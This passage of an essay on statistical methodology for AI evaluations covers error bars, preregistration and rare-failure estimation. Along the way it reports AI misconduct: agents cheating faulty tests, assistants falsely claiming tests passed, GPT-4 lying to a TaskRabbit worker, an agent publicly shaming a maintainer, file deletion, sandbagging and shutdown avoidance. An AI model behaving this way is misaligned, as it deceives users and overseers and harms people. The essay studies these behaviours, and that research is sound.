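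For this case, Miller's planning formula replaces the bracket in the earlier formula with ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B, where ω² is the variance between questions that remains after pairing and the other terms are the variance from randomness in each model's answers. With 198 questions and Miller's illustrative variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even with no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions.

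All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the same pattern may not hold for a behaviour such as false reporting. A new version of an assistant might give false reports on quite different prompts from the old one, and then pairing would help much less.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless researchers want to study the model at that lower temperature ("Don't touch the thermostat!" section). Answers do vary less at lower temperatures.

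In a true-or-false test, let the chance of a right answer again be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At T = 1, one answer to a random question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from luck. At T = 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if the chance was above one half and wrong if it was below. This removes the luck but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total for one answer per question is unchanged. With many answers per question, averaging at T = 1 removes the luck and brings the variance down to 1/12, but at T = 0 it remains 1/4, three times as high.

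Lowering the temperature can also change the average. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of questions. Its average score at T = 1 is 67%, but its score at T = 0 is 75%, because three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half. The bias is worst for uncommon behaviours such as the false "Yes", which disappear from the results at T = 0 if another reply is always more probable.

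Wang found the first of these effects in real data. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise on a code reasoning test came from randomness in the model's answers, while at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Some results on refusals seem to favour low temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. Judge models labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often the label from one seed, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five.

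| Seeds used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is 100% only because the five seeds are the standard of comparison. This also inflates the other rows, because their one or three seeds are among the five they are compared with. The T = 0 column shows how well one run predicts other runs at T = 0, which is of little use to someone whose users get replies at T = 1.

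Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels with different seeds, depending on the model. Rounding differences probably explain part of this, and inconsistent judging explains another part. For 9 of 154 requests where Qwen 2.5 had given five identical replies, the judge did not give all five the same label.

Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. They could for a single request, but the overall refusal rate is much steadier. Even if the model had decided whether to refuse each of the 876 requests by tossing a coin, changing the seeds would move the overall rate by only about 1.7 points (one standard deviation). A team that wants the overall rate should therefore use its samples on more requests, while a team worried about one dangerous request should sample that request many times.

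### Error bars that are too narrow

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this interval for tests with thousands of questions but argue that it fails below a few hundred. For 1 false report in 20 runs, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate can't be negative. For 0 in 20, it has zero width at 0%, which implies certainty that the assistant never lies, and 20 honest reports can't establish that.

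In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, which spread the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula does much worse for rates close to zero, which safety researchers often study. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of samples of 100 runs contain no instance, and every one of these samples yields a zero-width interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1, or a simple Bayesian interval. For one instance in 20 runs, the Wilson interval goes from 0.9% to 23.6%. Their criticism applies to one step of Miller's method and doesn't affect the split of the variance, which doesn't depend on a bell curve.

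The right formula doesn't help if it leaves out a source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines choices that researchers usually make once and then forget, such as the wording of the prompt and the judge model. According to Kaplan's summary, Messing found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

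One of Messing's experiments used 4,676 contests between pairs of chatbots. Three judge models scored each contest under five wordings of the judging prompt, and Messing took the average of all fifteen combinations as the target. With one judge and one wording, the intervals performed reasonably at 100 contests, but at 2,000 contests nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which differed slightly from the target. Because the target is only a consensus of three judges, the test shows that the intervals don't account for disagreement between judges, but it can't show which judge was right.

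In a safety test of 141 prompts, disagreement between judges about which particular replies were safe accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording accounted for about 4%. The wordings were deliberately similar, though, so 4% is probably too low. Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A larger design at 120 times the cost would cut it by only another 3%.

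Some published error bars leave out even the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software agents, reports intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. Wang calls this incorrect, because users care about how an agent does on tasks in general. Messing counted 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard and found that the published intervals separate 4 of them. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and the choice of software connecting the model to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

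### Null tests and known doses

A team can check its error bars by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, used this idea to build a method for measuring whether further training has changed a model's tendencies. The method resembles how a laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice, weighing a known weight, and stating the smallest difference the scale can detect.

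Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs, and had another model paraphrase each one six times. A second set of 30 covered acceptance of human oversight, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. A judge model decided whether each reply was acceptable. Because paraphrases of the same question tend to get similar replies, Kaplan calculated intervals using the question as the unit. This correlation increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold.

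For the null test, each of 40 set-ups (a version of a model with particular settings) answered every self-interest question twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, although nothing had changed. The 95% intervals for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected from correct intervals. If they had excluded zero in 10 cases, Kaplan would have known that the error bars were too narrow.

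A method that never detected anything would also pass the null test, so Kaplan created changes of known strength. He further trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the proportion of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. With Qwen's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 5 percentage points when 25% of the training answers were harmful, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%.

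When a comparison shows no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could have been missed. With reasoning switched on, Qwen looked the same after training on 75% harmful answers as after training on correct advice, and the data limited any difference to about 3 points in either direction, which is much more informative than "no significant change". The harmful requests had only 35 questions and no paraphrases, so the smallest reliably detectable change was between 11 and 23 points, and finding no change there is little evidence that none occurred.

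Kaplan and Messing seem to disagree about judges, but they measured different things. Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, found that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and concluded that more questions would help more than a better judge. Messing compared different judges, which can each be consistent and still differ from one another. If a judge makes the same mistakes about both versions of a model, many of those mistakes cancel when the versions are compared, but they remain in an estimate of one model's rate.

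The main limit of a null test is that it can't detect an error that affects both samples equally; it detects only noise that differs between them. Kaplan's two samples, for example, came from the same server, so the test couldn't detect differences between servers. Readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points across servers, and some of the comparisons between doses involved different servers. A team that plans to compare results across servers or months should run its null test across them as well.

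### Biased prompts

Critics can accept the statistics and still object that more runs don't correct a biased set of prompts. Suppose the assistant gives false reports in 6% of ordinary requests, but the researchers' prompt contains a phrase that raises the rate to 15%. With 100 runs they might get an interval from 9% to 23%, and with 10,000 they would get 14.3% to 15.7%. The second interval is much narrower, but it still excludes the 6% rate for ordinary requests. Messing concedes the point, saying that a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech would yield "precise and incomplete estimates".

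Miller's framework assumes that the questions are a random sample from some larger population. Researchers who write 20 prompts to provoke deception haven't drawn a random sample. At best, their error bars apply to other prompts that the same people might have written in the same frame of mind.

Kaplan's results show how much can depend on a condition that a team holds fixed. The bound of about 3 points for Qwen was correct with reasoning on, but the same trained weights were 30 points worse with it off. No number of extra runs with reasoning on would have revealed this. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven tendencies had also shown no clear change, even though the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

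The objection is right about general claims, but it has less force against a rate claim that states its prompt and settings, because 15% is the correct rate for the prompt with the leading phrase. Comparisons between model versions are also partly protected, since a slant that affects both versions equally cancels out. But the comparison would be biased if the new version responded more strongly to the leading phrase than the old one.

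The objection also doesn't justify small samples, because a team with 20 runs has the same bias and more noise. Researchers who want to make a general claim have to change where the prompts come from. They can draw them at random from real use, if they have access to it, or have several people write them independently. A slant shared by all of one person's prompts won't show up in the differences between them, but with several independent authors it shows up as a difference between authors, which the standard error can include.

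## The case for committing in advance: preregistration and its record

Error bars describe the runs a team reports, but not the prompts it tried and dropped. Suppose two versions of a coding assistant are equally honest, and a team compares them with 20 different prompts, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the team publishes only a comparison that gave a false alarm, readers will see an adequate sample and a correctly calculated interval.

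People who think this is the main danger want researchers to preregister their studies, which means publishing a dated plan of the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

### Cheap trials and many choices

Vaccaro makes a detailed case for preregistering experiments on language models. A researcher who studies how a model behaves writes the prompts, chooses the scoring and pays a few cents per trial, and so can try hundreds of variations. Psychologists can also vary their experiments in many ways, but every variation needs new participants, payment and time, so few teams can try that many. Engineers can rerun a standard benchmark for very little money, but they don't choose its questions or scoring.

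Twelve wordings, three models, four temperatures, three ways of treating refusals and three scoring rules make 1,296 possible specifications, and a researcher could defend any of them. Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices, including some that few readers would think to ask about, such as whether an agent keeps its memory between trials. Vaccaro also shows in a demonstration that defensible settings can support opposite conclusions.

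Researchers can search for a result without being dishonest. They often rewrite a prompt when the first replies look wrong and stop when the replies look right, which feels to them like fixing a bug. A search can also look like a robustness check. A finding that holds in three models from three companies is weaker evidence if the team tested six models and left out the three that disagreed.

### What a plan has to fix

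Vaccaro's template covers the whole experiment. The table lists its main fields, with example entries a team might write before comparing two versions of the coding assistant.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version names and dates of access; for public weights, the checkpoint and any compression |
| Prompts | The full text of the system message, the user's request and any examples |
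| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, seeds 1 to 750, at most 4,000 tokens per reply |
| Pilot history | Fifteen wordings tried on the old version; this one gave the most false reports |
| Refusals and retries | Count a refusal as honest; repeat a timed-out request once, then drop it |
| Primary outcome | Share of runs that report passing tests when the log shows no test |
| Scoring | Version and prompt of the judge model; a person settles unclear cases |
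| Decision rule | Announce a difference only if its 95% interval excludes zero |
| Stages | If the first 50 runs contain no false reports, switch to the harder set of bugs |

The rule for counting refusals can decide which version looks better, so a team that picks the rule after seeing the data can pick the conclusion. Suppose the old version gives 12 false reports in 200 runs and never refuses, while the new one gives 10 false reports and refuses 60 times. If the team counts refusals as honest, the new version looks better, with a false-report rate of 5% against 6% for the old one. If the team leaves refusals out, the new version looks worse, because its rate becomes 10 in 140, or 7.1%, while the old one's stays at 6%.

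Readers need to know how many wordings a team tried while piloting, because the team may have kept the one that gave the result it expected. Vaccaro doesn't treat piloting as misconduct. A team that tried fifteen wordings may only have been removing ambiguities.

The decision rule can be a significance test, but a team can instead commit to estimating a rate and reporting the interval, or to a prediction to be scored against later data. The team also labels each analysis as confirmatory (testing a hypothesis from the plan) or exploratory. If the team wants to check other prompts or models, it lists them all beforehand and reports the results for every one.

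Staged designs let a team change an experiment in response to early results, as long as the team has already specified in its plan what it will change and when. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers switch to harder items from a reserve set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

### Registering a one-dollar experiment

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them as saying that it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. The expense of a human study discourages researchers from running it secretly before they file the plan, but a dollar is too little to have that effect.

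In the current version of their paper, Horton and colleagues offer two other remedies for what they call prompt hacking. One is to repeat the experiment under many variations of the prompt, and the other is to publish the code. They did both for a question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, had a model write ten versions with other goods and events, and had it write ten more meant to provoke different answers.

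Vaccaro answers that low cost makes a safeguard more necessary because it makes searching easier. Reviews of published research are a precedent, since anyone can reanalyse old papers for almost nothing, and researchers in that field now widely endorse registering their reviews. This precedent shows the need for a safeguard, but not that registration can meet it when a secret first run costs a dollar.

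Vaccaro's reply about open code is stronger. Published code lets anyone repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't show the earlier prompts. A sceptic could use the code to try other prompts, which would test a general claim better than any plan, but Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do this. The prompt variations that Horton and colleagues recommend have a similar weakness, because the team decides which ones to report. Registering the list removes that choice. Open code and prompt variations therefore work better with preregistration than in place of it.

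### Registering after a secret pilot

Suppose a team secretly compares the two versions of the assistant with 20 prompts, finds one significant difference, registers that prompt and runs it again. If the difference was luck, the new runs will probably not show it, because the risk of a false alarm is back to 5%. Even a dishonest registration therefore gives some protection, provided the new runs use fresh random draws. A team that reuses its pilot seeds with deterministic software will get the same replies and the same lucky result, so a plan should name unused seeds.

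The prompt may instead contain a phrase that really affects the new version more than the old one. The difference will then appear in the registered runs and in every honest replication. The comparison claim is true for that prompt, but the team will probably present it as a finding about the assistant, even though 19 other prompts showed no difference.

Vaccaro answers that the template asks for the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun. This should work on careless researchers, who would otherwise forget or omit the pilots. It does little to stop a liar, since no one can tell from the registered runs that 19 others came before them.

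In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This method depends less on trust because nobody outside the developer can pilot on a model before its release.

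Thomas and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which was very unlikely that year. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each model, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time. In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task.

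They also registered their own test on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 44 of the 184 usable results crossed the threshold, so a combination picked at random would have failed on the next model about 76% of the time. The hacks failed almost as often, 73% of the time. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time. Many of these hacks may therefore have been luck, which fresh data from the same model could also have revealed. In the review task, 12% of all results crossed the threshold but 26% of the hacks carried over, so a biased prompt sometimes works on the next model too.

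The method still prevents researchers from tuning a prompt to one particular model, and the median wait for an eligible model was only about ten days. It suits general claims about models and studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. It can't test the claim that one existing version of an assistant lies more than another, because the next release is a different model. For that claim, a team could register a rule that selects the prompts later, for example by drawing them from an outside collection with a seed based on a future lottery result.

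A researcher could also register ten plans privately and show readers only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a larger site, makes plans public after an embargo.

### Unexpected discoveries

Some researchers fear that compulsory plans would discourage the unplanned exploration that has produced many of the field's discoveries. Vaccaro replies that a team can still report a surprise as exploratory and then register a follow-up. This mostly answers the concern, because a follow-up that might take a year with human participants may take an afternoon with a model. But Vaccaro also wants reviewers to treat unregistered findings as preliminary, which goes too far for claims that a behaviour occurs at all. An authentic transcript that shows the assistant reporting tests it never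 ran is just as conclusive without a registered plan.

### Parapsychology's record

Parapsychologists have used both forms of commitment for long enough to compare the results. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published studies it had accepted on the basis of their plans alongside ordinary papers. Wiseman and colleagues (2019) had an assistant remove the page identifying each paper's type before two of them counted the hypotheses and significant results. In the papers accepted on their plans, 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) had significant support, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the others. Neither topic nor publication date explained the gap. But the journal apparently didn't keep the plans, so nobody can check whether the researchers followed them.

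The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a public study registry since 2012. Its staff review every plan for a confirmatory study, and nobody can change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Watt and Kennedy (2015), in *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry*, found faults in virtually every first submission. One team planned to compare groups with different questionnaire scores but hadn't specified the cut-offs between groups, so it could have tried several and kept the ones that gave the best result. A plan to have a judge model score deception from 1 to 10 would have the same fault if it didn't specify which scores count as deceptive.

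Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared the registry's confirmatory studies with unregistered ones in the same nine journals. The registered studies supported 16% of their hypotheses (16 of 100), while the unregistered ones supported 46.6% (95 of 204). Among the registered experiments, 33% supported at least one hypothesis, compared with 63% of the unregistered ones.

The differences are large, but nobody assigned studies to the two groups at random. Researchers who register may also use larger samples or tighter controls. Watt runs the registry and was one of the two people who coded the studies, and this time the paper mentions no blinding. The unregistered studies had all reached a journal, while some registered results may appear only on the registry's website. Part of the gap could come from unregistered failures that nobody published. Registration is meant to prevent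 both unpublished failures and flexible analysis, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

Missing results are a smaller problem. Only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results. Of the other 15, eight had yet to report and researchers had discontinued five. If all 15 had tested the average number of hypotheses and confirmed every one, the share of registered hypotheses confirmed would rise from 16% to only about 40%. Studies that don't confirm their hypotheses are also more likely to go missing, so the true share is probably below 16%.

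If psi doesn't exist and the experiments were sound, about 5 of the 100 registered hypotheses should have succeeded by luck, but 16 succeeded. Believers could take the excess as weak evidence for psi, though flawed experiments could also produce it. Wiseman and Watt point out that a registered experiment can still leak cues or randomise its targets badly, and Watt and Kennedy say that their registry checks whether a plan is complete, not whether its design rules out other explanations. Similarly, registering a prompt that hints at the desired answer doesn't remove the hint.

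### Whether anyone has to check the plan

Evidence from psychology is less consistent. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that had no preregistered plan. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. However, Scheel and colleagues, whom Wiseman and Watt cite, found a very large gap in positive results for psychology's registered reports.

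| Studies | Who checked the plans | Positive results, registered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | Journal editors | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Koestler registry | Registry staff | 16% | 46.6% |
| Psychology, registered reports | Journal reviewers | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, prize or badge | Mostly the researchers themselves | about 68% | about 68% |

Wiseman and Watt attribute the difference to scrutiny. They think a registry helps only if somebody examines the plans and nobody can hide them. In 2014, Watt and Kennedy found that researchers using OSF could see their results before deciding whether to make a registration public. A team could then present its successful studies as preregistered and keep the other registrations private.

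The table fits this explanation, but its rows also differ in subject, period and method of counting. A comparison within psychology gives the explanation little support. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found an average effect, measured as a correlation, of 0.18 in 16 registered reports and 0.22 in 73 other preregistered studies. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, and 16 reports are too few to settle the matter.

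There is better evidence that researchers depart from plans that nobody checks. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found that only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. A deviation can improve a study, but readers who see a preregistration badge will assume the team followed its plan unless the paper states otherwise.

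### Preregistered studies of language models

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them. In one experiment, teams shared a record of their members' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

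Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and the range in which each result should fall. Predicting a range is a stronger commitment than predicting a direction, because a result can be too high or too low. Vaid discloses that the pooled analysis of all the experiments was planned afterwards. Vaid also reports revising the automatic detector used for scoring after 22% of the submissions it flagged as cheating in the first experiment turned out not to be cheating.

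But these plans are not yet public. Vaid saved them in the project's own repository and promises to release them with the published article. Until then, readers have to trust that the plans came first. Even after the release, the dates alone will prove little, because whoever saves a version can set its date. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each plan when it was written would have established its date without revealing its contents.

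The result hardly depends on this. Neither luck nor a choice between two reasonable statistical tests would produce a gap between 4% and 94% in samples of this size. The wording of the instructions is a more serious concern. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. A later registered experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In that experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it. Even a plan that quotes the instructions in full can't show how much one sentence affects the results.

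Studies of how models learn have also used preregistration. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models to measure what a single passage of training text does to the finished model. They fixed their main measure and comparison in dated repository entries before any of the models existed. The comparison showed no detectable difference between the effects of a passage about a real person and one about an invented person. They had registered it as a test of true against false text, but reinterpreted it after seeing the result because the real person's name also appeared elsewhere in the training data. They disclose this change in the paper, and they kept the measure and the test the same.

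None of these papers mentions an outside review of its plan. Thomas and colleagues filed theirs with AsPredicted, and the other two teams used their own repositories. Vaccaro recommends OSF, but Wiseman and Watt describe registration in mainstream psychology as largely self-policed. No registry seems to review plans for language model experiments as the Koestler unit does for its field. Wiseman and Watt suggest that researchers in particular specialties set up their own small registries. Speed would be a problem for a language model registry, since the Koestler registry took in 98 plans in 13 years and Vaid wrote 17 for a single paper.

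## The case for reporting single instances

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a user's files in one run out of 10,000. A preregistered study with 750 runs and correct error bars has a 93% chance of not recording a single deletion. People who accept single documented cases want anyone who sees one to publish the transcript without waiting to measure a rate.

If users run the assistant a million times a day, it will delete files about 100 times a day. The team would need to see about 15 deletions, which would take about 150,000 runs, to measure the rate to within half its value in either direction, but the developer can start looking for the cause after one deletion.

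Short tests miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, a judge model found at least one harmful reply for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

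### What one transcript establishes

A transcript shows that a behaviour's probability can't be too small, because the behaviour turned up in a number of runs that somebody could feasibly make. Nobody needs a transcript to show that the behaviour is possible in the strict sense. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a sampled model can produce any text unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

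A single instance sets a rough lower limit on how often a behaviour occurs, and that limit depends on the number of runs. If a behaviour appears once in 200 runs, its rate under those conditions is probably at least 1 in 3,900, because at any lower rate the chance of seeing even one case would be below 5%. If the single case came from a million runs, the same calculation gives 1 in 20 million. A transcript published without the number of runs shows that the behaviour can occur but gives almost no information about how often.

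An existence claim also has to state correctly the conditions under which the behaviour occurred. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, by posing as a blind person who needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the prompts and transcript aren't public. GPT-4 may well have written the lie, but readers can't tell how much help it had.

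### Rare events and the rule of three

If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 runs is 63%. The average number of cases is one, but some sets of 10,000 runs contain two or three and others contain none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues mistakenly treat an average of one harmful output a day as a certainty of at least one each day.

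The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a team sees no cases in n runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no cases in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper bound if no cases appear |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
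| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

A developer who has made 300 clean runs can't use them to refute a user who reports a 1-in-10,000 failure, because both of them should expect 300 runs to be clean at that failure rate.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Yang, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that safe deployment depends on how often a rare failure occurs rather than on whether it can occur. Several teams have looked for ways to estimate such rates without millions of runs.

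Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. For each query, they measure the probability that a reply shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, they can calculate this probability without ever seeing the sentence in a reply, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their model assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻³, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent has been multiplied by two-thirds, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and for 100,000 it is 10^−0.89, or 13%.

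Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. But each forecast is based on the ten riskiest queries in the test and assumes users will later send the same kinds of queries.

Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration when estimating how often the original model misbehaves. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. As Yang and colleagues note, this method needs examples of the failure to begin with, so a documented case can be a starting point for measuring how often the failure occurs.

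Yang and colleagues avoid that requirement by training the altered model on a substitute signal, and they tested events as rare as one in a billion. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote a larger share of the sampling to partial replies that seem to be heading towards the failure. All three sampling methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed commercial models.

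### False cases from judge models

Few teams can read 10,000 transcripts, so they use a judge model to find the bad ones. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it will produce about ten false positives. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there will also be about one real case, so the measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general result that false positives dominate the error when the target is rare. Somebody therefore has to read every flagged transcript before counting it as a case, which is quick when there are only about eleven.

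The judge in the study by Angell and colleagues needed to be extremely accurate. If it had wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would have found a "harmful" reply to 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave one. But it found one for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, so its average false-alarm rate there was at most about 1 in 50,000. If it was equally accurate on Llama's replies, most of the 74% is real.

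Judges also miss cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judge flagging 0% of runs puts no upper bound on the true rate unless people have checked what the judge misses. If a judge catches one case in five, no flags in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 5% instead of 1%.

The same problem affects reports from real users. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for transcripts of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers or users didn't intend) and related behaviour. A judge model scored 183,420 posts and accepted 895, which described 698 separate incidents. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce all 895. The researchers had compared the judge with human reviewers on only 52 posts. Even if all 52 had been harmless and the judge had rejected every one, its false-positive rate could still have been as high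 as 6%.

The total is therefore uncertain, but some of the individual cases are well documented. In the highest-scoring one, a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which hadn't explicitly asked for anything like this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected drug reactions. Nobody can vouch for every report, but researchers can still use the reports to decide what to investigate.

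### The ape-language comparison

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think research on scheming relies too heavily on striking cases. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express something new, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations.

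Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for a positive result, recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming. Besides relying on anecdotes, many studies lack a control condition or a stated null hypothesis (the ordinary explanation the data would have to rule out). Perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, because random sampling produces some mistakes without bad intent. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. A model that was just following instructions would also do this.

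Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic wording. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may follow these instructions inconsistently, and researchers may report that it "attempts to avoid shutdown". Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as contradictory advice about which dessert to recommend.

They recommend publishing each anecdote with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a description of the circumstances. They also want researchers to use control conditions, define scheming in advance, and take more care with words such as "deception". To show deception, a researcher needs evidence that the model represents the truth while stating something false.

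These are good standards for claims about what a model tends to do, but they are too strict for testing a developer's assurance that a model never does something, because one authentic counterexample refutes that assurance without a control condition. Researchers also can't completely avoid mental vocabulary when they describe deception, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself.

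Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers should sometimes release preliminary findings quickly as an early warning, but deny that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They worry about groupthink and damage to the field's credibility. I think both sides can be right, because deciding whether to believe a finding is different from deciding what to do about it.

After one credible report that an agent deleted files, a developer can restrict the agent's file access without raising their own estimate of how often it deletes them. Similarly, a homeowner can leave the house when a smoke alarm sounds while still thinking the cause is probably burnt toast.

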